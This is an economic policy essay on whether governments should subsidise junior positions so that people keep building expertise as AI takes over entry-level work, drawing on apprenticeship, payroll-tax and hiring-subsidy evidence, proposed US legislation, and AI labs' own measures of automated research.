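Apprenticeship starts were about 40% higher than predicted among carpenters and electricians, and nearly seven times the prediction among office managers. Australia is unlikely to have suddenly needed that many apprentice office managers.

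People who worked in the apprenticeship system told the Treasury that some businesses had turned existing employees into apprentices to collect a subsidy worth half their wages. Much of this was within the rules. At one accounting firm, all but one of the employees began an apprenticeship in workplace health and safety. In extreme cases, employers enrolled workers without telling them.

Officials noticed within days and tightened the rules after three weeks. In occupations outside the trades, an employer could claim for at most 30 existing workers, and only if those workers moved to more secure jobs, for instance from casual to part-time work. Some employers got around this by backdating contracts or by moving staff to another company they owned, where the staff counted as new.

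Relabelling was harder in the trades because an apprentice usually has to attend college in person, often one day a week, and the employer has to pay for that day. The law also requires the qualification in many trades. Training for office jobs could be done online, and nobody needed the certificate to do the work. A subsidy meant to protect beginners from AI would go mostly to office jobs, where Australia's scheme worked worst. Medicine is an exception because hospitals already train junior doctors under supervision towards a qualification they need to practise.

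Employers who respond most to a subsidy may also teach the least. Some take on apprentices to develop future skilled staff, while others mainly want cheap labour now. Bowers and colleagues cite research suggesting that the second group responds more to payments because it bases its decisions on short-term costs. But in a study of Australian bricklaying firms, 27% of employers both responded strongly to subsidies and saw more than 90% of their apprentices finish.

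The Australian Government (2026) says its pandemic apprenticeship payments helped protect apprentices' jobs but were too expensive to continue. It now wants to concentrate incentives on occupations with critical shortages. An independent review published by DEWR, the federal employment department, found that the money could be better aimed at additional apprenticeship starts and completions.

### A tax cut for young workers in Sweden

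Sweden tried something closer to a wage subsidy for all juniors. Between 2007 and 2009 it cut the payroll tax employers pay on workers aged 26 or under from 31% of wages to about 15%, with no other conditions.

Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019) compared these workers with slightly older ones and found that the tax cut raised young people's employment rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. If 60 of every 100 young people had jobs before the cut and 62.5 had them afterwards, the government would be cutting the tax on 62.5 jobs to get 2.5 additional ones, or one in 25. The cut was worth 16% of wages, so each additional job would cost the government 25 × 16%, or four times the worker's wage.

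However, the effect was about twice as large in later years, which would roughly halve the cost. It also lasted after people became too old for the tax cut, and three years after Sweden repealed the cut, employment in the formerly subsidised age group was still as high as at its peak. The subsidy may have built skills that kept people in work. But job advertisements also became less discriminatory against the young during the tax cut and stayed that way after it ended, so employers may simply have come to view young workers more favourably.

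The extra employment came mainly from young people leaving or losing their jobs less often, and less from increased hiring. This makes the Swedish design a poor match for the American problem described earlier, which is mainly that firms hire fewer young people.

A payment for each new hire targets that problem more directly. Belgium once offered employers a subsidy for hiring unemployed young people with little education. It raised their chance of finding a private-sector job within a year by 10 percentage points. Those who had finished secondary school spent about eight more months in private-sector jobs over the next six years. But this work mostly replaced public jobs and self-employment, so their total employment hardly changed.

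That might count as success for a policy against skill loss, which aims to move people into jobs where they learn particular skills, even though it is close to failure for a policy against unemployment.

### Who ends up with the money

If juniors' pay stays the same, the law firm with 25 subsidised juniors keeps nearly all of its $250,000. It gets $200,000 for 20 juniors it would have employed anyway, and part of the other $50,000 covers its losses on the five it would have let go. Among the juniors, only those five benefit, by keeping their jobs.

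In a competitive market, firms would bid up juniors' pay, so each of the 25 would get some of the money. As with a tax, the split depends on whether firms or juniors can adjust more easily. If a 1% rise in pay draws 3% more applicants and a 1% fall in the cost of juniors leads firms to hire 1% more, juniors get a quarter of the subsidy, or $2,500 each, and firms keep $7,500. When many graduates compete for few places, firms can fill those places without raising pay and will keep most of the money.

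In Sweden, young workers' pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers, even after six years. Saez and colleagues point out that this contradicts the standard theory, in which the market wages of subsidised workers rise. Firms that employed many young people got richer from the tax cut and expanded. They also raised pay for their whole staff, including people too old to qualify, presumably because firms dislike paying two people differently for the same work.

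Older workers can also lose. If a junior costs $60,000 and a 45-year-old paralegal costs $55,000, a $10,000 subsidy makes the junior cheaper. Bowers and colleagues report that a Czech scheme of subsidised traineeships reduced youth unemployment, but some of the trainees seem to have displaced regular employees. Such displacement weakens the job-creation case for subsidies more than the skill-preservation case, since the junior still gets her practice. But a government that ignored the harm to the paralegal would be helping one worker at another's expense.

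Middlemen took part of the Australian subsidy. Some were training companies, and others were brokers that had not existed before the subsidy. They offered to arrange everything in return for the first quarterly payment, which could be A$7,000 of the A$28,000 available in the first year.

A government that wants juniors to have the money could pay them instead of their employers. In theory, it makes no difference who receives the subsidy, because juniors who were paid directly could accept lower salaries and firms would hire more of them. In practice, a large law firm sets one starting salary for everybody and might not cut it, and the minimum wage prevents cuts in the worst-paid jobs. Schaffa, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that a subsidy paid to employers may do more for employment than one paid to employees, because people don't respond to incentives as smoothly as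 the theory assumes. The government therefore has to choose between paying firms, which would largely keep the money, and paying juniors, which may not persuade firms to hire them.

### Paying only for growth

Governments can avoid paying for existing jobs by subsidising only increases. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, proposes this for training in the Investing in American Workers Act. According to Warner (2025), employers would get a tax credit worth 20% of any increase in their spending on training workers who earn $96,000 or less. A firm that raised this spending from $1 million to $1.2 million would receive $40,000, whereas a credit at the same rate on all of its training would cost the government $240,000. The pay limit would exclude new lawyers at the largest firms, which don't need the subsidy.

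This works less well for junior positions, because AI is reducing their number. The law firm that cuts its juniors from 30 to 25 when it would otherwise have cut them to 20 has saved five positions but would get nothing, because it has not grown. To reward it, officials could pay for every junior above 20, which would lower the cost per additional position from $50,000 to $10,000. But they would have to know that the firm had planned to keep 20. If they guessed 15, they would pay for ten juniors to get five additional ones. If they guessed 25, the firm would have no reason to keep more than 20.

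Growing firms benefit because they can collect the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway. Germany once paid employers a bonus for taking on disadvantaged school-leavers as apprentices, provided the firm had more apprentices than its average over the previous three years. According to Bowers and colleagues, an evaluation by Bonin and others found that the bonus had little effect on the number of apprenticeships and typically did not influence hiring decisions. Most of the money went to employers who had already chosen the young person.

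A rule based on last year's numbers also gives firms a reason to hire in bursts, because each junior they take on this year raises next year's threshold. A new company has no past numbers, so an employer could set one up and put its juniors there, much as some Australian employers moved staff between companies.

Governments can also limit the subsidy to the places or occupations that need it most. Bowers and colleagues think this would have prevented some of the abuse in Australia. But an earlier Australian scheme suggests that targeting does not guarantee additional positions. In 2019 the government allocated A$120 million to a wage subsidy for apprentices outside the big cities, in occupations with skill shortages. The scheme supported 2,715 new apprenticeships, but the total number begun in those regions rose by only 523 that year. Other things may have pushed the total down, and nobody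 made a proper comparison, but the numbers are consistent with employers having hired most of the 2,715 apprentices even without the subsidy.

### Paying for completion or proven skill

A government could pay the subsidy only when the junior finishes her training. Firms would then have no reason to relabel an office manager as an apprentice for a year and then cancel the apprenticeship. Before the pandemic, Australia typically paid employers A$1,500 at the start of an apprenticeship and A$2,500 at the end, and the evidence on whether this raised completion rates was mixed. Studies from other countries likewise show that paying employers leads more people to start apprenticeships, but there is no clear evidence that more people complete them.

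This may be because an employer can't make an apprentice stay, so it values a payment less if it depends on her staying, and because the money comes late, when the firm needs it least. Employers valued the large early payments in the pandemic scheme because apprentices are least productive in their first months. Paying early helps honest employers most, but it also gives dishonest ones the money before they have taught anything.

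Completion payments can also be very expensive. Bowers and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Deloitte Access Economics, a consultancy, estimated the cost of each additional completion under several Australian schemes. The estimates ranged from about A$16,000 for one incentive to about A$530,000 for a scholarship. Deloitte gave no figure for schemes without a statistically significant effect, which probably cost even more per additional completion.

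The SKILL Act, a bill by the Californian congressman Sam Liccardo, would give tax credits to employers that support college training programmes. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026), an employer would get $2,500 for each student who completes the programme and another $2,500 for hiring a graduate. The $500 million available each year would cover 100,000 graduates hired this way. Students would do much of their learning before their first job, which fits Rayo's suggestion that graduates should start above the level of the software, but this training would not replace the practice they used to get once they were in work.

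The best way to avoid subsidising jobs in which nobody learns is probably to pay firms for skill itself. A junior lawyer could sit an independent examination without AI after two years, and her employer would receive the subsidy if she could find the dangerous clause in an unfamiliar contract. A firm that had let software do her reading would probably not receive it. None of the evaluations described here tested a payment like this. Firms would choose the graduates most likely to pass and teach them what the examiners ask. An examination also can't easily test the judgement that juniors pick up from watching how a partner handles a client.

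Every condition also makes the subsidy harder to claim. The United States has long offered the Work Opportunity Tax Credit to employers who hire people from disadvantaged groups. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, reports that very few eligible employers and workers use it, partly because of the paperwork. The center adds that a credit on the company's tax return may have little influence on the manager who decides whom to hire. It would prefer that the government pay part of the wage directly for a limited time, which is simpler and is roughly what Australia did.

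### Training in AI is not training for the job

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2025), a bill by the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is sometimes mentioned alongside proposals to protect juniors. It would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 a year for each employee, so a firm would get the full credit by spending about $8,300 on an employee. The credit would cover courses in subjects such as prompt engineering and machine learning, wages while employees attend, and AI training that a firm provides itself. Firms could not also deduct the amount of the credit from their profits, so a company that pays 21% tax would gain at most $1,975 a year per employee.

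The bill doesn't require a firm to hire, keep or promote anyone. A firm could replace ten juniors with software, teach 20 partners to use it, and claim up to $50,000, so the government would be helping to pay for the automation. In *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act*, Rep. Gottheimer describes the bill's purpose as teaching people to use, manage and build AI systems, and the credit might well do that. It could even help beginners learn their trade if the courses taught them to ask an assistant for explanations, as the more successful programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but the bill doesn't require or encourage such courses. The bill was still a proposal in September 2026, when Osmonbekov surveyed the bills before Congress.

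OpenAI's proposal is broader and much vaguer. In an April 2026 policy paper, the company suggested incentives for firms to "retain, retrain, and invest in workers", along with possible taxes on automated labour (Fortune, 2026). PQ Magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base* adds that the incentives would depend on wages and that OpenAI compares them to existing incentives for research and development.

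An incentive based on wages would favour senior staff over juniors unless it were capped. At 10%, a firm would receive $6,000 for a junior on $60,000 and $40,000 for a partner on $400,000. OpenAI has not said who would qualify or at what rate, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, has no heading for a subsidy for junior positions.

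### A subsidy for a first job

In *Betting on Humans* (2026), the policy writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball propose something closer to a true junior-position subsidy. Employers could deduct 50% of the wage of anyone starting a first job or entering a new industry, with the rate falling by 10 percentage points a year over five years. American employers can already deduct wages in full, so this only makes sense as an extra deduction. For a company that pays 21% tax, the extra deduction for a junior earning $60,000 would be worth $6,300 in the first year and $18,900 over all five.

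That is much less than the $26,000 a year that the firm in the earlier minimum-wage example needed to break even on a junior whose work software could do. A start-up without profits would get nothing until it owed tax. Leicht and Ball also want to raise the corporate tax to fund policies like this, which would make the deduction more valuable. At a rate of 28%, it would be worth $8,400 in the first year.

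Leicht and Ball give a different reason for the subsidy. Nobody yet knows how a firm should use juniors alongside AI, and firms that stop hiring them stop trying to find out. If one law firm found a good way to do this, its rivals could copy it for free, so each firm has too little reason to experiment. This argument does not depend on contract review remaining useful. It would justify a subsidy for a few years while firms experiment, and Leicht and Ball would end theirs after perhaps a decade.

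They admit that employers would try to collect the subsidy without earning it, and think government would need much better labour statistics before it could choose which occupations to cover. The Australian scheme supports both points. They also suggest that a senior partner who cares about the firm's future already has an incentive to train successors. The more such partners there are, the more of the subsidy would go to positions that firms would have kept anyway.

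### Tying the subsidy to a tax on AI

Several proposals would take the money from AI companies. Supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say his bill would fund job training and paid work that leads to a credential, which resembles an apprenticeship payment. Senator Warner's second bill, the National Workforce Transition Fund Act, would end the immediate deduction for equipment in AI data centres for five years, according to his *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). The money would pay for training accounts, tuition and grants to employers that retain or redeploy staff, among other things.

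Much of this revenue would be temporary. In the earlier example, a company buys $1 million of servers and has to deduct the cost over ten years instead of at once. It pays $189,000 more tax in the first year, but $21,000 less in each of the next nine, which adds up to the same amount. The fund would be spending money that later budgets have to do without, and the government's lasting gain would be the interest on the tax it collected early.

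Raghuram Rajan links the tax and the subsidy more closely. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), he proposes a tax on AI tokens that starts low and rises gradually, and a tax credit for additional training. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the worker remains employed, even if she leaves the firm that trained her.

That last condition is the cleverest part of Rajan's proposal because it directly addresses poaching. Suppose the credit for training a junior is $3,000 a year for three years, or $9,000 in total. If a rival hires her after one year, the firm that trained her can still use the remaining $6,000. An ordinary retention payment would stop when she left, penalising the firm just as others began to benefit from its training. Still, $9,000 would rarely be enough by itself. In the earlier example, a firm that expected its junior to leave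 after four years stood to lose $38,000.

The credit suits beginners less well. It pays for training people a firm has already hired, and the safest way to collect all three parts is to train somebody who is sure to stay in work, so an experienced lawyer is a safer choice than a graduate. This bias towards experienced workers matters less for Rajan's stated aim, which is to have firms retrain and retain workers through repeated waves of automation. A government that wanted to protect entry-level learning would have to restrict the credit to people in their first few years of work and check what they were taught.

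Rajan also suggests that firms might be allowed to use the credit only against their token tax. The subsidy could then never cost more than the tax raises, which avoids the shortfall that can arise with Afrouzi and colleagues' frontier subsidy. But a firm that used no AI and kept its juniors on contract review would get nothing, because it would owe no token tax.

The link also weakens the incentives to train juniors and to limit AI use. At a rate of 2%, a firm that spends $500,000 a year on tokens owes $10,000 in tax. If it trains three juniors, it gets $9,000 of credit a year. A fourth would add $3,000, but the firm could use only $1,000 of it, and a fifth would add nothing it could use. Once the firm has unused credit, the tax no longer discourages it from using more AI, because that credit cancels any further tax until it runs out. Congress could fix this by letting firms sell unused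 credits to others that owe the tax. A firm that uses no AI could then earn money by training beginners, as long as firms together owed more in token tax than they held in credits.

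## Will the skills still be worth paying for?

A junior lawyer who starts work in 2027 with the help of a subsidy probably won't make partner before the mid-2030s. If software can advise clients as well as a partner by then, the government will have paid for a skill that few people need. If it can't, and law firms stopped hiring juniors in 2027, training new partners will take about another ten years, however much the government spends. Governments have to decide whether to subsidise training before they know which will happen. The best evidence so far comes from the companies that build AI, since they can use the newest models before anyone else.

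### How much senior work AI does at the laboratories

Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder. But senior programmers mainly decide what to build and whether the result is good enough, so the share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how much of their work it does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a better one, the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs.

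By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Claude's February share at less than 1%.

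According to the same report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore grading its own contribution, and a different judge might well have put the share at 15% or 40%. But a grading error seems unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1% in six months.

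METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has checked part of this. Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks, and much of a senior person's job is to work out what the task should be.

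Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more cautious. It found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, and found that people remain involved even where AI has automated some of the steps. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI can help researchers a great deal without making them unnecessary.

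OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents do even worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave recent models thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement.

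A laboratory that needs people may not need people with ten years' experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude did more work per instruction for those who knew the subject well. But the gap in success between intermediate and expert users was modest. If that held generally, a subsidy would only have to get juniors to an intermediate level, which takes much less time and money than making them experts. Experts may have attempted harder tasks, though, which would hide some of their advantage.

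AI could also make the remaining experts more valuable. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' coding agents cost $23,000 a day. If an expert's judgement saves a tenth of that, it is worth $2,300 a day. An occupation might then need half as many experts as before but lose more from each one it failed to train.

Programming and AI research may also be poor guides to law or medicine. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, and an AI model can practise on millions of such problems. But a bad clause in a contract may cause no trouble for years, and the client may never learn that a better lawyer would have spotted it.

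### The probability at which a subsidy breaks even

Even specialists can't say when AI will stop needing expert supervision. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues judge the existing evidence insufficient to forecast whether AI research will be fully automated, and report that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether it was heading that way. A government can still work out how likely a shortage of experts would have to be for a subsidy to be worth its cost.

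Suppose it takes ten years to train an expert in an occupation, and a subsidy would keep 8,000 more juniors in it. In the earlier law-firm example, each additional junior cost the economy at most $25,000 a year, so the subsidy would cost up to $200 million a year for ten years. If AI takes over senior work in that time, the economy gets nothing for the money. If it does not, then without the subsidy a shortage begins in year 11 and costs $1 billion a year in delayed work and avoidable mistakes. The shortage lasts ten years, because employers need that long to train replacements once they notice it. The subsidy would prevent 80% of the damage.

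Since the subsidy and the shortage last equally long, the probability at which the subsidy breaks even is

p = C × (1 + r)^T / (s × L)

where C is the annual cost of the subsidy, L is the annual cost of the shortage, s is the share of the shortage that the subsidy prevents, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years between paying and benefiting. At a discount rate of 4%, this gives 200 × 1.48 ÷ 800, or 37%.

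That is the probability of a shortage, which happens only if people are still needed for senior work and the loss of entry-level jobs leaves too few people able to do it. If a minister thinks the first is 60% likely, and the second is 50% likely if the first holds, a shortage is 30% likely and the subsidy isn't worth its cost. Doubts about whether beginners are losing practice therefore weaken the case for the subsidy as much as doubts about the future of senior work.

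The longer it takes to train an expert, the longer a shortage lasts. The table varies only the training time in the example, keeping the ten years of subsidy, and gives costs at today's value.

| Years needed to train an expert | Cost of the subsidy | Damage it prevents if there is a shortage | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion | None, because it never pays |
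| 5 | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 67% |
| 10 | $1.6 billion | $4.4 billion | 37% |
| 15 | $1.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 27% |

If training takes two years, employers should wait for a shortage before training people, but if it takes 15, the subsidy is worth having even if a shortage is unlikely. The cost of the shortage is the hardest figure to estimate, and it affects the result as much as any other. If it were $500 million a year instead of $1 billion, the break-even probability for training that takes ten years would double to 74%.

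### When to wait for evidence

A government can end a subsidy within a year or two, but it cannot train a missing cohort retroactively. This difference favours starting early, provided the government is willing to stop. In the example, suppose it becomes clear after three years whether AI will take over senior work. A government that stops at that point has spent only $555 million at today's value, so the probability at which the subsidy breaks even with never having one falls from 37% to 17%. Firms lobby to keep their subsidies, so the law would need an expiry date.

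But the government could spend nothing for three years and start the subsidy only if experts still looked necessary. Waiting saves the $555 million, but if experts do turn out to be needed, three of the ten cohorts will have gone untrained. If all cohorts matter equally, that loses 30% of the $4.4 billion benefit, or about $1.3 billion. Starting now is then better than waiting only if a shortage is more than 42% likely.

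People who miss out at 23 may be able to start at 26, as many do after a recession. If the delay lost just 15% of the benefit, starting now would be better only above a threshold of 84%. But firms might close their training programmes while the senior staff who taught in them retire. If that lost half of the benefit, the threshold would be 25%. Waiting is therefore best where people can start late, and riskiest where training depends on teachers and institutions that would be hard to rebuild.

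How soon useful evidence will arrive also matters. A government that waited the five to ten years Erik Hurst thinks economists need would wait about as long as it takes to train a partner. Some signs could appear sooner. Insurers might agree to cover AI advice that no expert has reviewed, which would suggest that a subsidy is unnecessary. Or the pay of experienced lawyers might start to rise much faster than that of other graduates, which would suggest that a subsidy should have started earlier.

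### Learning outside ordinary entry-level jobs

Skills can be preserved without preserving the old jobs. Cheaper training would lower the break-even probability for any given shortage.

Surgeons have tested simulators as one alternative. In a trial published in 2002, Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 surgical trainees to practise on a virtual-reality simulator or to have only their usual training. Each trainee then operated on a patient's gallbladder, and assessors counted errors on video without knowing who had used the simulator. The simulator group made 1.2 errors on average, and the others made 7.4. The trial was small and tested one manual procedure, and all the trainees were already working in a hospital.

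A law firm could do something similar with its old files, by giving a junior the contracts from a merger that went wrong and seeing whether she finds the clause that caused the trouble. A month of this each year would cost $5,000 in salary for a junior on $60,000, and the partners would have to spend some time on it. She would see more dangerous clauses in that month than in a year of routine review, but she would not learn how a real client reacts to bad news. A graduate without a job would still need somebody to pay her while she practised.

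Required practice is cheaper still, but it only helps people who already have the skill. American pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A hospital could similarly have radiologists write down their own opinion of some scans before they see the software's. This takes a few minutes per scan, and the patient still gets the benefit of the AI.

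Government can also pay for training posts directly, as it does for doctors. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals to train residents, who are qualified doctors learning a specialty. In 1997 Congress capped the number of posts Medicare would support at each hospital. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that about 70% of teaching hospitals exceeded a cap in 2018. Hospitals evidently paid for many posts themselves, presumably because residents do useful work, so part of a larger subsidy would have gone to posts that already existed. If AI did more of that work, hospitals might cut the posts they pay for themselves.

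Residencies avoid some of the abuse in Australia's apprenticeship scheme, because employers can't relabel workers in other jobs as trainee surgeons. But officials have to decide how many posts to fund about a decade before they know how many specialists patients will need. Congress left the 1997 caps largely unchanged for more than 20 years.

Juniors might also learn by checking what AI produces. There will be plenty of this work if AI does most of the drafting, and it can require skill. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how a Google model spent 11 hours looking for ways to speed up a large program. Human reviewers accepted two of its optimisations and rejected four. The accepted ones cut one step's running time by about 40% in long sessions, but the run was useful only because somebody could tell which changes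 to keep.

A beginner may not be able to make that judgement, and reading finished work may not teach her how. Since the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned least when AI wrote everything, a junior should probably mark up the contract herself before she compares her version with the software's. The firm could also plant known errors in some of the AI's drafts and record how many she catches. Training her this way would preserve much of the practice, but it takes about as long as the old way, so a firm under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to let her just approve the draft.

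An occupation may need far fewer trained people if the aim is only to have someone who can take over when AI fails. In the example above, a country might fund 500 training posts instead of supporting 8,000 additional juniors. At $100,000 each, including supervision, the posts would cost $50 million a year, a quarter of what the subsidy costs. They would train enough experts for a reserve, but too few if clients still wanted a human partner for everyday advice.

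### Where the case is strong and where it is weak

The value of preserving a skill depends on how long training takes, how much damage a mistake does, and whether the law holds a person responsible for the work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) uses similar criteria to explain why AI changes some jobs more than others. Its examples are illustrative, but they show how much the answers can vary within one country. The table applies these criteria to several kinds of work.

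| Work | Time to train | Cost of a mistake | Does a person have to answer for it? | Case for preserving skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | About ten years | Often irreversible | Yes | Strong |
| Company audits | Several years | Investors and lenders rely on false accounts | Yes, an auditor has to sign | Strong for judgement, weak for bookkeeping |
| Arguing cases in court | Several years | The client may lose a case it should have won | Usually | Fairly strong |
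| Programming | A few years | Varies, and tests catch many errors | Rarely | Uncertain, because AI is improving so fast |
| Routine customer calls | Weeks | The customer has to call again | No | Weak |

The case for subsidising skills is weakest in call centres because employers can quickly reverse automation that proves a mistake. Ravindran and colleagues estimate that a human agent in India costs 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a professionally managed AI voice service costs 4 to 9. They also cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI will cost more than many offshore agents by 2030, as suppliers stop selling it below cost. If that happens, companies can hire and train people again within weeks. Klarna, a payments company, has already reversed some of its customer service automation because quality suffered.

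Whether a skill will still be worth paying for also depends more on the task than on the job title. According to a January 2026 analysis by Anthropic, if AI took over everything people already use Claude for, property managers would lose bookkeeping but still negotiate contracts. Travel agents would lose the planning of complicated trips but still sell tickets. Subsidising firms to teach beginners to plan trips would preserve the skill that AI supplies most cheaply. For lawyers, the same reasoning favours paying for practice in court over practice in reading standard contracts, unless people learn to argue about contracts by reading them.

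Legal responsibility is a weaker argument for a subsidy than it seems. If an auditor has to sign the accounts, firms will need auditors for as long as the law stands, but the signature protects nobody if the auditor can't find the errors. The requirement also gives firms a reason to train successors, so a subsidy would partly duplicate an incentive they already have. Medical skills are probably the most worth keeping, but medicine has one of the weaker cases for a new subsidy because many governments already pay for doctors' training. Auditors and trial lawyers get less public support for training, so a subsidy might make more difference there.
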